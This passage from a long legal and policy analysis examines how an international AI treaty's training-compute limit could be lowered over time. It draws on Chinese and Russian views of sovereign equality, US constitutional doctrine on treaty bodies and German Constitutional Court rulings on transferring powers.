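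China proposed WAICO on the same day as the action plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November. Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that the foreign ministry was still working to get the organisation running.

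*Интеллектуальное большинство* (Sytnik, 2026), a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a WAICO council in which each member has one vote. The council is to decide by consensus and, where it cannot, apparently by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founding members joined and voted, 26 could pass a decision, and China would need 12 allies to block one. China insists on consensus in arms control but has sponsored an AI body in which it could be outvoted.

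But China would not have much to lose. WAICO covers only civilian uses of AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. China is also unlikely to be isolated among members that chose to join an organisation it founded and hosts, and the United States has not joined. WAICO's voting rule is good evidence that China can reconcile majority decisions with sovereign equality, but weak evidence that it would let a majority lower a limit on its own laboratories.

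The July 2026 position paper bears more directly on the problem of updating. In it, China proposed a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risk of large AI models, and called for rules that keep pace with the times. The standard would need revision as models improve, and somebody would have to decide when a model moved into a higher risk class. Tao and Sun's account does not name a body or voting rule for these decisions. It does include China's claim that countries may choose their own path of AI development, which would be hard to reconcile with a binding cap unless each country had accepted the cap as part of its path.

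"Equal sovereignty" could therefore support two different treaties. If equality means that nobody can bind a state against its will, every party needs a veto over new limits. If it means an equal share in decisions, one vote each and a two-thirds majority would be enough. China has also complained that rich countries have too much weight in existing institutions. In its June 2026 white paper on global governance, it asked for more representation for developing countries at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, TRT World reported. Both institutions decide by weighted votes, so China was asking for those countries to have a larger share of the votes.

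China may also reject a cap because of who proposes it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development and continued American limits on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Because Amodei made both proposals together, the response does not show how China would treat a limit that applied equally to both countries.

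### Russia's position on AI

Russia has said less about a general AI regime and has taken its firmest positions on weapons. It opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and wants talks to stay in a UN forum in Geneva that works by consensus. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on such weapons, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. That month it was also one of two states to vote against a resolution on military AI.

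Russia's position on civilian AI is close to China's. In their 2025 declaration, the two governments opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or endanger their sovereignty, and asked that AI systems be reliable, explainable and "human-centric". Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, signed the WAICO agreement for Russia. None of these positions includes a limit on training compute, and Russia's preference for consensus on weapons suggests that it would want a veto if such a limit were proposed.

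### A shield for governments, or for weaker states

Critics regard this doctrine as cover for governments that want to avoid scrutiny. A commentator on the legal website Lawfare judged that the 2016 declaration was partly meant to justify China's actions in the South China Sea and Russia's in Ukraine. A summary by the American Society of International Law quoted an analysis calling it "a defensive political document". Russia's invasions of Ukraine since 2014 are the best evidence for the critics' view, since no reading of non-intervention permits one state to seize another's territory. The Yukos ruling is a domestic example, because it protected the Russian state from its own former investors.

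The hypocrisy of two governments does not refute this principle, which many other states hold for their own reasons. Twenty-nine Asian and African governments, many of them newly independent, met at Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955 and adopted ten principles that included sovereign equality and non-intervention. The legal scholar Antony Anghie argued in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that European powers had built international law partly by denying sovereignty to the peoples they ruled. China had a related experience, since British and American citizens there answered to their own countries' courts until 1943 under treaties that foreign powers had imposed by force.

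Consensus can also protect small countries from large ones. Van den Bossche, in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making*, argues that it gives every member an equal voice, at least in theory, and that states are unlikely to obey majority decisions against their vital interests. In practice, a large economy can block a decision alone far more easily than a small one, which may face threats to its trade or aid. Majority voting with one vote per country may therefore serve small states better than a veto they are afraid to use.

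WAICO's membership shows their interest in having a say. Its first 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Sytnik, however, doubts that formal equality in the council will matter much while a minority of states controls the models, computing power and data.

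Smaller states do not always follow Russia when it invokes sovereignty. In September 2024 Russia tried to add a clause on non-interference in domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement with an annex on digital technology and AI. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the Russian proposal, and the motion passed by 143 votes to seven. An AI commission of one American and one Chinese delegate would give both powers the veto they want. But if the treaty later admitted Togo or Kazakhstan on the same terms, those countries would have to accept limits on which they had no vote.

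## US constitutional limits on treaty bodies

A veto in an AI commission would stop foreign governments from outvoting the United States, but it would not settle whether a limit that the American delegate accepts also binds an American company. That is a constitutional question that US courts have only partly answered. Judges have refused to enforce some decisions of treaty bodies and have warned that a statute giving such decisions the force of law might be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether Congress may pass such a statute.

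### Who may make American law

An international rule can become American law through a statute or, if the rule is self-executing, through a treaty that the Senate approves under article II of the Constitution. Under article I, section 7, a bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. If a statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty rule, courts follow whichever came later. Congress can therefore free American companies from a treaty limit by passing a new statute, although the United States would then be in breach of the treaty.

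A council that lowers a limit follows neither procedure, so its decision can bind a company only if Congress or the Senate has approved it in advance. Two other constitutional rules may restrict that approval. The Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, but foreign governments would choose most of a treaty council's members. The nondelegation doctrine rests on the opening words of article I, which give all federal legislative power to Congress. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress leave decisions to others if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is lenient, and the court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. It has upheld an instruction as loose as to regulate in the "public interest".

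### The methyl bromide case

The leading American case on treaty bodies concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Farmers inject it into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the treaty to require developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005. Article 2H(5) of the protocol allows exceptions for "critical uses" that the parties agree on.

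The United States asked to exempt about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then met again in March 2004 and allowed 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties also attached the conditions that governments take account of available stocks and check that users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need.

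In December 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule allowing the full 7,659 tonnes of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA should have subtracted American stocks from new production and kept them for critical uses. Those stocks seemed to be at least as large as the country's whole allowance. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the protocol. The group reasoned that because the protocol leaves the exemptions to the parties, the parties' conditions limit what the EPA may allow.

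The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected this argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the parties' decisions are not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts cannot enforce them. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. To avoid ruling on whether Congress could do either, he read the statute and the protocol as creating a political commitment, which governments enforce by negotiating. He wrote that if the United States had a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and the parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think the agreement had changed American law.

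The ruling is narrower than Randolph's language suggests. The court interpreted one statute and did not hold that Congress lacks the power to give a treaty body's decisions legal force, so his constitutional warnings are dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts. He also wrote that such agreements are not the law of the land "without congressional action", which leaves open the possibility that Congress could make them law. In a concurring opinion, Judge Harry Edwards called the holding "precise and limited". He agreed with it because nothing in the protocol suggested that these decisions bind domestic courts, and because the decisions filled a gap in the treaty instead of interpreting unclear words. He added that the court was not deciding whether the judgments of an international tribunal could bind the United States.

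*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, criticises the court for refusing to apply clear language in both the protocol and the statute. The criticism is partly persuasive. Under article 2H(5), the ban applies except to the extent that the parties permit production, so the EPA had nothing to exempt until the parties had decided on an amount, and their decision must have had at least that legal effect. The court did not have to decide whether the EPA could exceed the agreed tonnages, because the EPA had kept to them and the dispute was about the conditions. A future court could still hold that an agency may not exceed a number the parties have set.

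### Adjustments and decisions

Both sides in the methyl bromide case agreed that the 2004 decision was not an adjustment. The difference matters because Congress wrote adjustments into the Clean Air Act, whose definition of the Montreal Protocol includes "adjustments adopted by the Parties" but does not mention decisions. The act also requires the EPA to tighten its rules if the parties adopt a faster schedule for a chemical. An adjustment therefore applies to American companies through a statute and an agency's rule.

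A chemical company could still argue that the definition itself gives the parties lawmaking power. The D.C. Circuit did not need to consider that argument.

Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. In 1998 it told the EPA to end production on a schedule no stricter than the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", which legislators could read before they voted. But if the parties had later moved the deadline up, the United States would have been obliged to other countries to phase out the chemical faster, while its own statute barred the EPA from requiring it. An AI statute tied to a treaty's limits as of a fixed date would create the same problem.

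### What a president can do alone

The Supreme Court took up a related question in the death penalty case of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen convicted of murder in Texas. The authorities had not told him that a treaty gave him the right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the treaty and owed him and 50 other Mexicans a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised his claim too late under state rules.

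In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not domestic law. A treaty commitment becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty shows an intention to be self-executing and the Senate approves it on that basis. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's judgments. Chief Justice John Roberts read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches. He also held that only Congress, not the president, could turn such a commitment into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of its international obligation.

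Roberts did not rule out treaties that give international judgments direct domestic force. Negotiators who wanted an AI council's limits to bind companies directly would need to say so plainly in the treaty. The risk is that judges would then have to decide whether the Constitution allows this. The D.C. Circuit could avoid the constitutional question in 2006 because it found that the texts could be read in a way that raised no constitutional problem. A treaty stating that the council's new limits were American law would not allow such a reading.

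### Is a treaty council like a federal agency?

Legal scholars disagree on whether courts should judge a grant of power to a treaty council more strictly than a grant to a federal agency. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that courts should presume an international body's decisions have no domestic force until Congress implements them. Julian Ku, who regards such grants as a threat to democratic government, proposed a "super-strong" version of this presumption in 2006, under which courts would refuse to treat a decision as domestic law unless Congress or the treaty makers had approved that effect in the plainest terms. Edward Swaine was more sympathetic to international delegation in 2004, partly because it disperses power. He also questioned the sharp distinction between domestic and international effects, since an international obligation can change what a government does even if no court enforces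 it.

John McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, would allow Congress to give international bodies power over Americans only through a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He accepts that problems such as pollution may require international bodies with real power, but argues that they are harder to monitor than federal agencies, that American voters cannot control them, and that undemocratic governments help choose their members. On this view, the trade panels under the 1992 North American Free Trade Agreement may have been unconstitutional, because Congress approved them by ordinary majorities.

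McGinnis rejects two absolute positions on the Appointments Clause. The first, which John Yoo argued in 1998 about the Chemical Weapons Convention, is that the clause forbids any foreign official to change Americans' legal rights. McGinnis objects that this would block even essential agreements. The second is that the clause does not matter, because international officials hold no office under American law. He objects that this would allow any grant of power, however broad.

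McGinnis's own solution protects the public mainly at the time the United States joins a treaty. But he hopes that the difficulty of winning American consent would push negotiators to build lasting checks into the treaty, which could include a cap on how far a council may change a numerical limit.

*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* defends the most permissive approach, in which courts apply the same lenient test to treaty bodies as to federal agencies. It argues that many international grants of power are narrower than domestic ones, that judges have no reliable way to measure how much discretion is too much, and that stricter review could keep the United States out of agreements that benefit it. But the note concedes that a body with an unrestricted power to amend its treaty by majority vote might fail even the lenient test. A council that could set any FLOP limit for any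 reason would have nearly that much power. The treaty would be safer from constitutional challenge if it allowed the council to lower the limit only to offset measured gains in efficiency.

Sovereigntists object that Congress can repeal an agency's rule but not an international obligation. However, a later statute would free American companies from the council's limit, so for those companies, at least, the council is more like an agency than its critics suggest.

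### Two recent rulings on delegation

The Supreme Court confirmed the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld, by six votes to three, a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge on telecommunications companies that pays for the fund, and Congress had named no maximum. The majority thought it enough that the statute called for "sufficient" funding and described the services and people to support. It also allowed a private company to estimate the fund's needs, because the FCC kept the final decision.

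On this reasoning, Congress could probably authorise an agency to limit training runs without setting a numerical limit itself, and let the agency consider a treaty council's recommendation. The comparison is imperfect because the FCC appoints the private company's board and approves its budget, whereas no American agency would control a treaty council, so the agency would need real power to reject the council's recommendations.

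Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine has even less force in national security and foreign affairs. A Supreme Court ruling on tariffs in February 2026 makes it less certain that an AI treaty would benefit from such an exception. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* held, six to three, that a 1977 law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency does not let him impose tariffs. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic and political importance. They refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs. The other three justices in the majority found the statute's ordinary meaning sufficient, so the court did not settle how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs.

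The justices also disagreed about which powers Congress may delegate. In his dissent, Clarence Thomas argued that the nondelegation doctrine covers only rules that set the conditions for depriving someone of life, liberty or property, and that power over foreign trade falls outside it. Gorsuch replied that the Constitution makes no such division among Congress's powers.

A cap on training runs inside the United States would be vulnerable under either view. It would regulate private conduct at home, probably with fines or prison for violations, and even Thomas thinks Congress must make that kind of rule itself. Limits on exporting AI chips would be easier to defend because they concern foreign trade. A president who tried to impose the treaty's new limit under an old, general statute would also risk losing in court, as Trump did over tariffs.

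*Major Questions About International Agreements*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, argues that courts should not use either doctrine to police delegations tied to international agreements. One reason it gives is that Congress cannot give precise instructions in advance, because the president has to negotiate with other governments. Another is that a court that strikes down an agreement may put the country in breach and damage its reputation. The first reason is strong for the original agreement but weaker for later changes to a limit, since Congress can at least say how far the limit may move.

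Lower courts have so far been lenient towards agencies. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected a refrigerant company's challenge to the EPA's system for dividing up allowances to produce and import hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The company had argued that Congress gave the agency no direction on how to divide them. According to ACHR News, a trade publication, 21 states filed briefs supporting the company's appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal on 22 June 2026 (Climate Litigation Database, *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*), which does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling. The case also concerned how to divide a total that Congress had fixed by statute, so it offers less support for letting an agency change the total.

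### How the Senate limits its consent

The Senate can attach conditions when it approves a treaty. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One requires the president to submit any later amendment to the Senate as a new treaty. Another covers additions to the lists of controlled chemicals, which can bind the United States without ratification. It requires the president to tell the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about a proposed addition within ten days, report on its likely effects and consult the Senate on whether to object.

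These conditions give senators warning of additions and a chance to apply pressure, but no veto. Because the conditions bind the president and not the treaty organisation, an addition would still bind the United States internationally if a president ignored them and let it pass. Other conditions protect companies from inspectors, for example by requiring a warrant if an owner refuses a search and keeping samples in American laboratories. Senators would probably ask for similar protections if inspectors were to enter data centres.

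Adding new chemicals to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment still needs full Senate approval. The Senate's most recent vote on the protocol concerned HFCs, which the parties agreed to phase down at a 2016 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. Congress had already passed a statute in December 2020 that set a schedule for cutting HFCs to 15 percent of their earlier level by 2036. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed. Senators also voted 96 to 0 to require the government to seek an end to China's treatment as a developing country under the protocol.

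American companies were already cutting HFCs under domestic law when the treaty obligation took effect. The parties can now speed up the treaty's HFC schedule by adjustment, without another Senate vote, but an adjustment would not change the schedule in the 2020 statute.

The Kigali vote shows that two-thirds of a divided Senate will sometimes approve an environmental treaty. But the chemical industry supported that treaty, and an AI limit might not have industry support. Presidents are also using the treaty procedure less. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes the procedure's "slow death" as presidents turn to executive agreements and, increasingly, to nonbinding commitments. A nonbinding AI deal could not by itself restrict a company.

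### Lowering the AI limit under American law

Suppose the Senate approves a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the council later lowers it to 10^23. If the council stays within its powers, the United States owes the other parties compliance from the day the new limit takes effect. But after *Medellín*, the president cannot order a company planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP to stop merely because the treaty requires the country to comply. Without a domestic rule, the company may lawfully go ahead, putting the United States in breach of the treaty.

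| Design | When the new limit binds the company | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that makes new limits directly applicable in court | The day the limit takes effect | High, because judges would have to rule on the delegation |
| Advance statute forbidding runs above the treaty's current limit | The same day | High, because Congress adopts numbers it has not seen |
| Statute letting an agency adopt the new limit | When the agency issues its rule | Low, if Congress sets a purpose and range and the agency may refuse |
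| US veto in the council, with no statute | Never | Low, because the limit has no domestic force |
| Fast-track vote in Congress | When the bill becomes law | Very low |

A US veto over a treaty body's decisions does not ensure that US courts will treat them as law. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the methyl bromide decisions by consensus, so the United States could have blocked them, but the D.C. Circuit still refused to treat them as law. However, a US delegate's agreement makes the president answerable for the new limit, which would help an agency defend a rule that adopts it.

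The agency design is the most practical way to make frequent changes. But if the statute requires the agency to copy whatever number the council chooses, a court may conclude that the council is making the law. Letting the agency refuse makes the statute safer, but then other parties can't be sure that the United States will comply. McGinnis argues that Congress cannot make an official's power depend on the approval of outsiders, so he would also object to a statute that let the agency act only after the council had acted. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency lower the limit based on its own findings, with the council's decision as evidence.

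Agency rulemaking also takes time, and the EPA needed about nine months to turn the parties' March 2004 decision into a final rule. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls by almost three-quarters in nine months. An AI statute would need a faster procedure, perhaps one that lets the agency issue a temporary rule at once and take comments afterwards.

A fast-track vote would avoid some of the delay of an ordinary statute. Since 1974 Congress has often used this procedure for trade agreements, promising to vote on a bill by a deadline and without amendments. The bill must still pass both houses and go to the president, so the procedure satisfies Article I. The trade version allows up to 90 days in session, which can take many months, although Congress could set a shorter deadline for AI. Either house can abandon the promise by changing its own rules.

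Giving Congress 60 days to object to a limit would be quicker, but a binding objection would have to be a statute, and the president whose delegate had accepted the limit could veto it. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president.

Congress could combine the agency rule with the fast-track vote. A statute might let an agency adopt any treaty limit between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if it finds that more efficient training justifies the change, and require a fast-track vote on any lower limit. The move to 10^23 would then need only an agency rule, but a later move to 10^21 would need a vote in Congress. Older tariff laws work in a similar way, and Roberts cited their caps and time limits in the 2026 ruling as examples of how Congress normally shares its powers.

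## German Constitutional Court limits on transferring powers

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled repeatedly on how far a legislature may consent in advance to rules that an international body will make later, a question the US Supreme Court has left open. Under the German rulings, parliament may approve an "integration programme", a treaty whose aims and powers are clear enough for members of parliament to know what they are approving. International bodies may then carry out the programme without asking parliament again, but parliament may not give them the power to enlarge it.

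### What the Basic Law provides

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, has separate rules for different kinds of commitment. Under Article 59(2), which covers ordinary treaties, a treaty that regulates Germany's political relations or a subject of federal legislation needs a statute of approval from the Bundestag, the elected chamber. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, also participates.

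Article 24(1) of the Basic Law allows a statute to transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation, so that the organisation's decisions can take effect inside Germany. Article 24(2) lets Germany join systems of collective security. Since 1992, article 23 has governed transfers to the European Union. These need a statute and the Bundesrat's consent, and two-thirds majorities in both chambers if they change or supplement the Basic Law.

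Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. The Court reasons that if parliament cannot abolish these principles by amending the constitution, it cannot give them up in a treaty either.

Voters can enforce these limits themselves. Article 38 guarantees the right to elect the Bundestag, and since 1993 the Court has held that a transfer of powers violates this right if it leaves the Bundestag with too little to decide. A German voter can therefore challenge a transfer to the EU before any particular EU rule has harmed them.

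### What the early approvals covered

In 1979 NATO decided to station new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe unless arms talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The talks failed, and in November 1983 the Bundestag endorsed the deployment by resolution rather than by statute. The Green parliamentary group sued the government, arguing that only a statute could let an American president decide whether to launch nuclear weapons from German soil.

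The Court rejected the claim in December 1984, with one judge dissenting. It held that article 59(2) applies to treaties, whereas the government had made a unilateral declaration within an alliance that parliament had already approved. The judges refused to extend the article to every important act of foreign policy, because the constitution leaves most such acts to the executive. They were willing to treat the American president's authority over the missiles as a transfer of sovereign powers, but found that the statutes approving Germany's entry into NATO and the stationing of allied troops covered the transfer. Parliament had passed those statutes in 1955, so a general approval was enough to authorize a very serious decision 28 years later.

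The Court set firmer limits in 1993, when it ruled on a challenge to the Maastricht Treaty by Manfred Brunner, a former European Commission official. The treaty created the EU and planned a common currency. One clause provided that the Union would give itself the means necessary to attain its objectives, which, read literally, could have let the EU decide its own powers and income. The judges allowed ratification after interpreting the clause as a statement of political intent that conferred no power. They held that parliament may not grant a blanket authorisation, and that the programme of integration it approves must be sufficiently definite.

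The German Constitutional Court reserved the right to check whether EU institutions stay within the treaty that the German parliament approved. EU law applies in Germany because a German statute gives it effect, and the statute covers only that treaty. An act outside the treaty is ultra vires, meaning beyond the powers granted, and does not bind Germans. Russia's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about the European Court of Human Rights in 2015, citing German case law.

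### When a treaty changes without an amendment

In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept. The alliance's founding treaty centred on defending members against attack, but the new document also provided for crisis operations outside their territory. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, argued that the concept amended the treaty and needed a statute.

The Court disagreed in November 2001. It concluded from the wording of the 1999 document and the absence of any ratification procedure that the allies had not meant to amend the treaty. It also found that the document stayed within what parliament had approved, because it kept to the treaty's essential content and the alliance continued to serve peace, as article 24(2) requires. The judges held that a government may help to develop a treaty through practice, but must return to parliament if the development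 departs from that essential content.

This standard gives governments a lot of room, since reasonable people can disagree about what is essential to a treaty. But German voters had another protection in this case. The Court had held in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve each deployment of German forces abroad, so parliament would still vote before German troops joined a crisis operation. When a treaty body lowers a limit on companies, there might be no comparable later vote.

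### The Lisbon judgment

The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 created several ways to change EU rules without ordinary ratification. Conservative Bundestag member Peter Gauweiler, the Left Party's parliamentary group and others challenged the treaty before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court's judgment, *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), is its fullest treatment of advance consent.

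The judges reasoned that the EU's authority comes from its member states, which remain the "masters of the Treaties", and that the Basic Law therefore prohibits giving the EU *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide the extent of its own powers. They accepted that international institutions develop views of their own and tend to interpret their powers broadly, and that a statute approving a treaty can only outline a programme whose results nobody can fully predict. But they held that where a treaty lets governments and EU institutions change its text without ratification, the German parliament keeps a "responsibility for integration" and must take part in the change.

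How parliament must take part depends on how much it could foresee when it approved the treaty.

| Clause in the EU treaties | What it allows | What Germany must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision | Heads of government rewrite rules on the EU's internal policies, without adding new powers | Pass a statute |
| General bridging clause | A move from unanimity to majority voting in almost any field except defence | Pass a statute |
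| Bridging clause for cross-border family law | The same move in that field | Pass a statute |
| Other special bridging clauses, such as those for environmental policy and the EU's long-term budget | The same move in a field the treaty already defines | Hold a vote in the Bundestag, and sometimes the Bundesrat |
| Flexibility clause | Measures that serve the EU's aims but for which the treaties give no specific power | Pass a statute |
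| Criminal law clause | Additions to the list of serious crimes on which the EU may legislate | Pass a statute |

The simplified procedure let governments change any of 172 articles, on subjects from the single market to monetary union. It could not add to the EU's powers, but the judges thought a German legislator voting in 2008 could hardly predict the results. They had a similar worry about the flexibility clause, which Lisbon had extended from the common market to almost all EU policies.

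The court's reasoning on the bridging clauses is the most useful for other treaties. Using these clauses requires unanimity, so Germany's government could always veto their use. The judges did not consider that veto enough, because a minister who agrees to give up unanimity may not foresee on which later decisions Germany will be outvoted. They held that approval given in advance has enough democratic legitimacy only if parliament can predict, when it ratifies the treaty, how much influence the country will lose. Parliament also could not approve future changes "in reserve", or let its silence count as consent. A veto for the president's delegate might satisfy an American sovereigntist, but the German judges were also concerned with whether parliament had authorised the government's representative to give the veto up.

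The Court found the Lisbon Treaty constitutional if Germany applied it in this way. But the accompanying statute gave parliament too weak a role, so Germany could not complete ratification until the legislature replaced that statute.

### How the Responsibility for Integration Act works

Parliament passed the replacement, the Responsibility for Integration Act, in less than three months. The act controls how Germany's minister votes in Brussels. Section 7, in an English version published by the Bundestag, covers the criminal law clause and any extension of the European Public Prosecutor's powers. The minister may approve such a proposal, or abstain, only after a German statute has entered into force, and must otherwise reject it. The rule covers abstention because, under the EU treaties, an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision.

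Schröder, Hapel and Last, researchers at the Bundestag, explain that the German representative likewise needs a statute before consenting under the general bridging clause. Section 8 applies the same rule to the flexibility clause, sometimes with odd results. For example, Germany needed a statute before it could vote for a 2013 regulation that gave legal force to the electronic edition of the EU's official journal. For most of the special bridging clauses, a Bundestag decision is enough.

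The act leaves EU procedures unchanged, but requiring national approval can make a simplified procedure slow. In March 2011 EU leaders used the simplified revision procedure to amend the treaties with two sentences permitting a rescue fund for countries that use the euro. The change took effect in May 2013, after every member state had approved it.

### Bond purchases and the patent court

In 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds to raise inflation, and within five years it held more than €2 trillion of them. German complainants argued that the bank was making economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to member states. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the programme in 2018.

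In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court held by seven votes to one that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Court of Justice had both exceeded their powers. It found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation target against the effects of its bond-buying programme on savers, house prices and public debt. It also found the European Court's review of this question too superficial to be a proper use of that court's authority. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the programme unless the ECB justified it within three months.

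The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, and in July the government and a large majority of the Bundestag accepted them. The German central bank kept buying bonds, and in April 2021 the Constitutional Court refused to order anything further. Two months later the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany for denying the primacy of EU law, but it dropped them in December 2021 after the German government promised to use all the means it had to avoid another such ruling. The disagreement over primacy remains, because the government's promise can't bind independent judges.

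The Court also intervened over the Unified Patent Court, which a group of EU states created by treaty to decide patent disputes. The Bundestag had approved the treaty unanimously in March 2017, but with only about 35 members present. epi, the professional body of European patent attorneys, reports that the Court upheld part of a complaint against the statute approving the treaty on 13 February 2020. It held by five votes to three that giving judicial power to an international court changed the content of the Basic Law, so the treaty needed the support of two-thirds of all members. Although the treaty was formally separate from EU law, the Court applied article 23 because the two were so closely connected. When the Bundestag voted again in November 2020, 570 of its 709 members were in favour.

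### A committee that can change annexes

The case closest to an adjustable AI limit concerns CETA, a trade agreement that Canada signed with the EU and its member states. A joint committee of EU and Canadian representatives can amend most of the agreement's protocols and annexes, which make up the bulk of its text. Both sides must agree to the committee's decisions. About 193,000 German citizens filed complaints, partly over this committee.

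In its first decision, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) allowed the government to approve CETA's provisional application while national parliaments considered the agreement. The judges thought blocking this might destroy the agreement and damage Germany's reputation as a negotiating partner. But they set three conditions. Only the parts that clearly fell within the EU's powers could apply provisionally, the committee's decisions needed enough democratic legitimacy, and Germany had to be able to end provisional application on its own.

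The government met the second condition through a statement recorded when EU ministers approved the signing. The statement committed the EU and its members to agree unanimously on their position before the committee took any decision within the member states' powers. The Commission also said it did not intend to propose amendments through the committee until the German case was over.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) rejected the complaints in February 2022, but doubted that such a committee satisfied the Basic Law's requirements for democratic legitimacy and oversight. The agreement's text was ambiguous about whether the parties had to approve the committee's changes to annexes. Germany had no seat of its own on the committee, and EU ministers usually decide the EU's position by qualified majority. Germany could therefore be outvoted within the EU and bound by a committee decision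 that both parties had formally accepted. The judges didn't have to settle the question, because they read the ministers' statement as giving Germany a veto during provisional application.

The ruling requires the consent of Germany's representative for the committee's decisions, but not a parliamentary vote. Foodwatch, a consumer group that helped to organise one of the complaints, overstated this in *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022), claiming that the committee could no longer decide without the German government and the Bundestag. The order does not settle what happens once CETA is fully in force. Three campaign groups have since challenged Germany's ratification, again objecting to the committees, according to Agence Europe's *Three German NGOs lodge a constitutional appeal against ratification of CETA*.

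The Federal Constitutional Court avoided a similar question in March 2026. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect internationally on 19 September 2025, seven weeks before the Bundestag approved them. The complainants argued that Germany was surrendering its sovereignty to the WHO and its director-general. The Court refused to hear the complaint, finding in its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2026) that the complainants had shown neither how the approving statute affected them directly nor that any unconstitutional transfer of powers had taken place. The order shows that a general complaint about lost sovereignty is not enough to get a hearing, but it does not approve amendments that take effect before parliament votes.

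### Does the Court protect voters or obstruct common rules?

Critics object that one country's judges can disrupt a rule that many countries share. If every national court decided for itself which EU acts were valid, the same bond programme could be lawful in France and unlawful in Germany. This is why the European Court of Justice insists that only it may declare an EU act invalid. Soon after the Lisbon judgment, the Berlin research institute SWP warned in *German Brakes on Integration* (2009) that the German Constitutional Court had fundamentally redefined the political and legal boundaries of integration.

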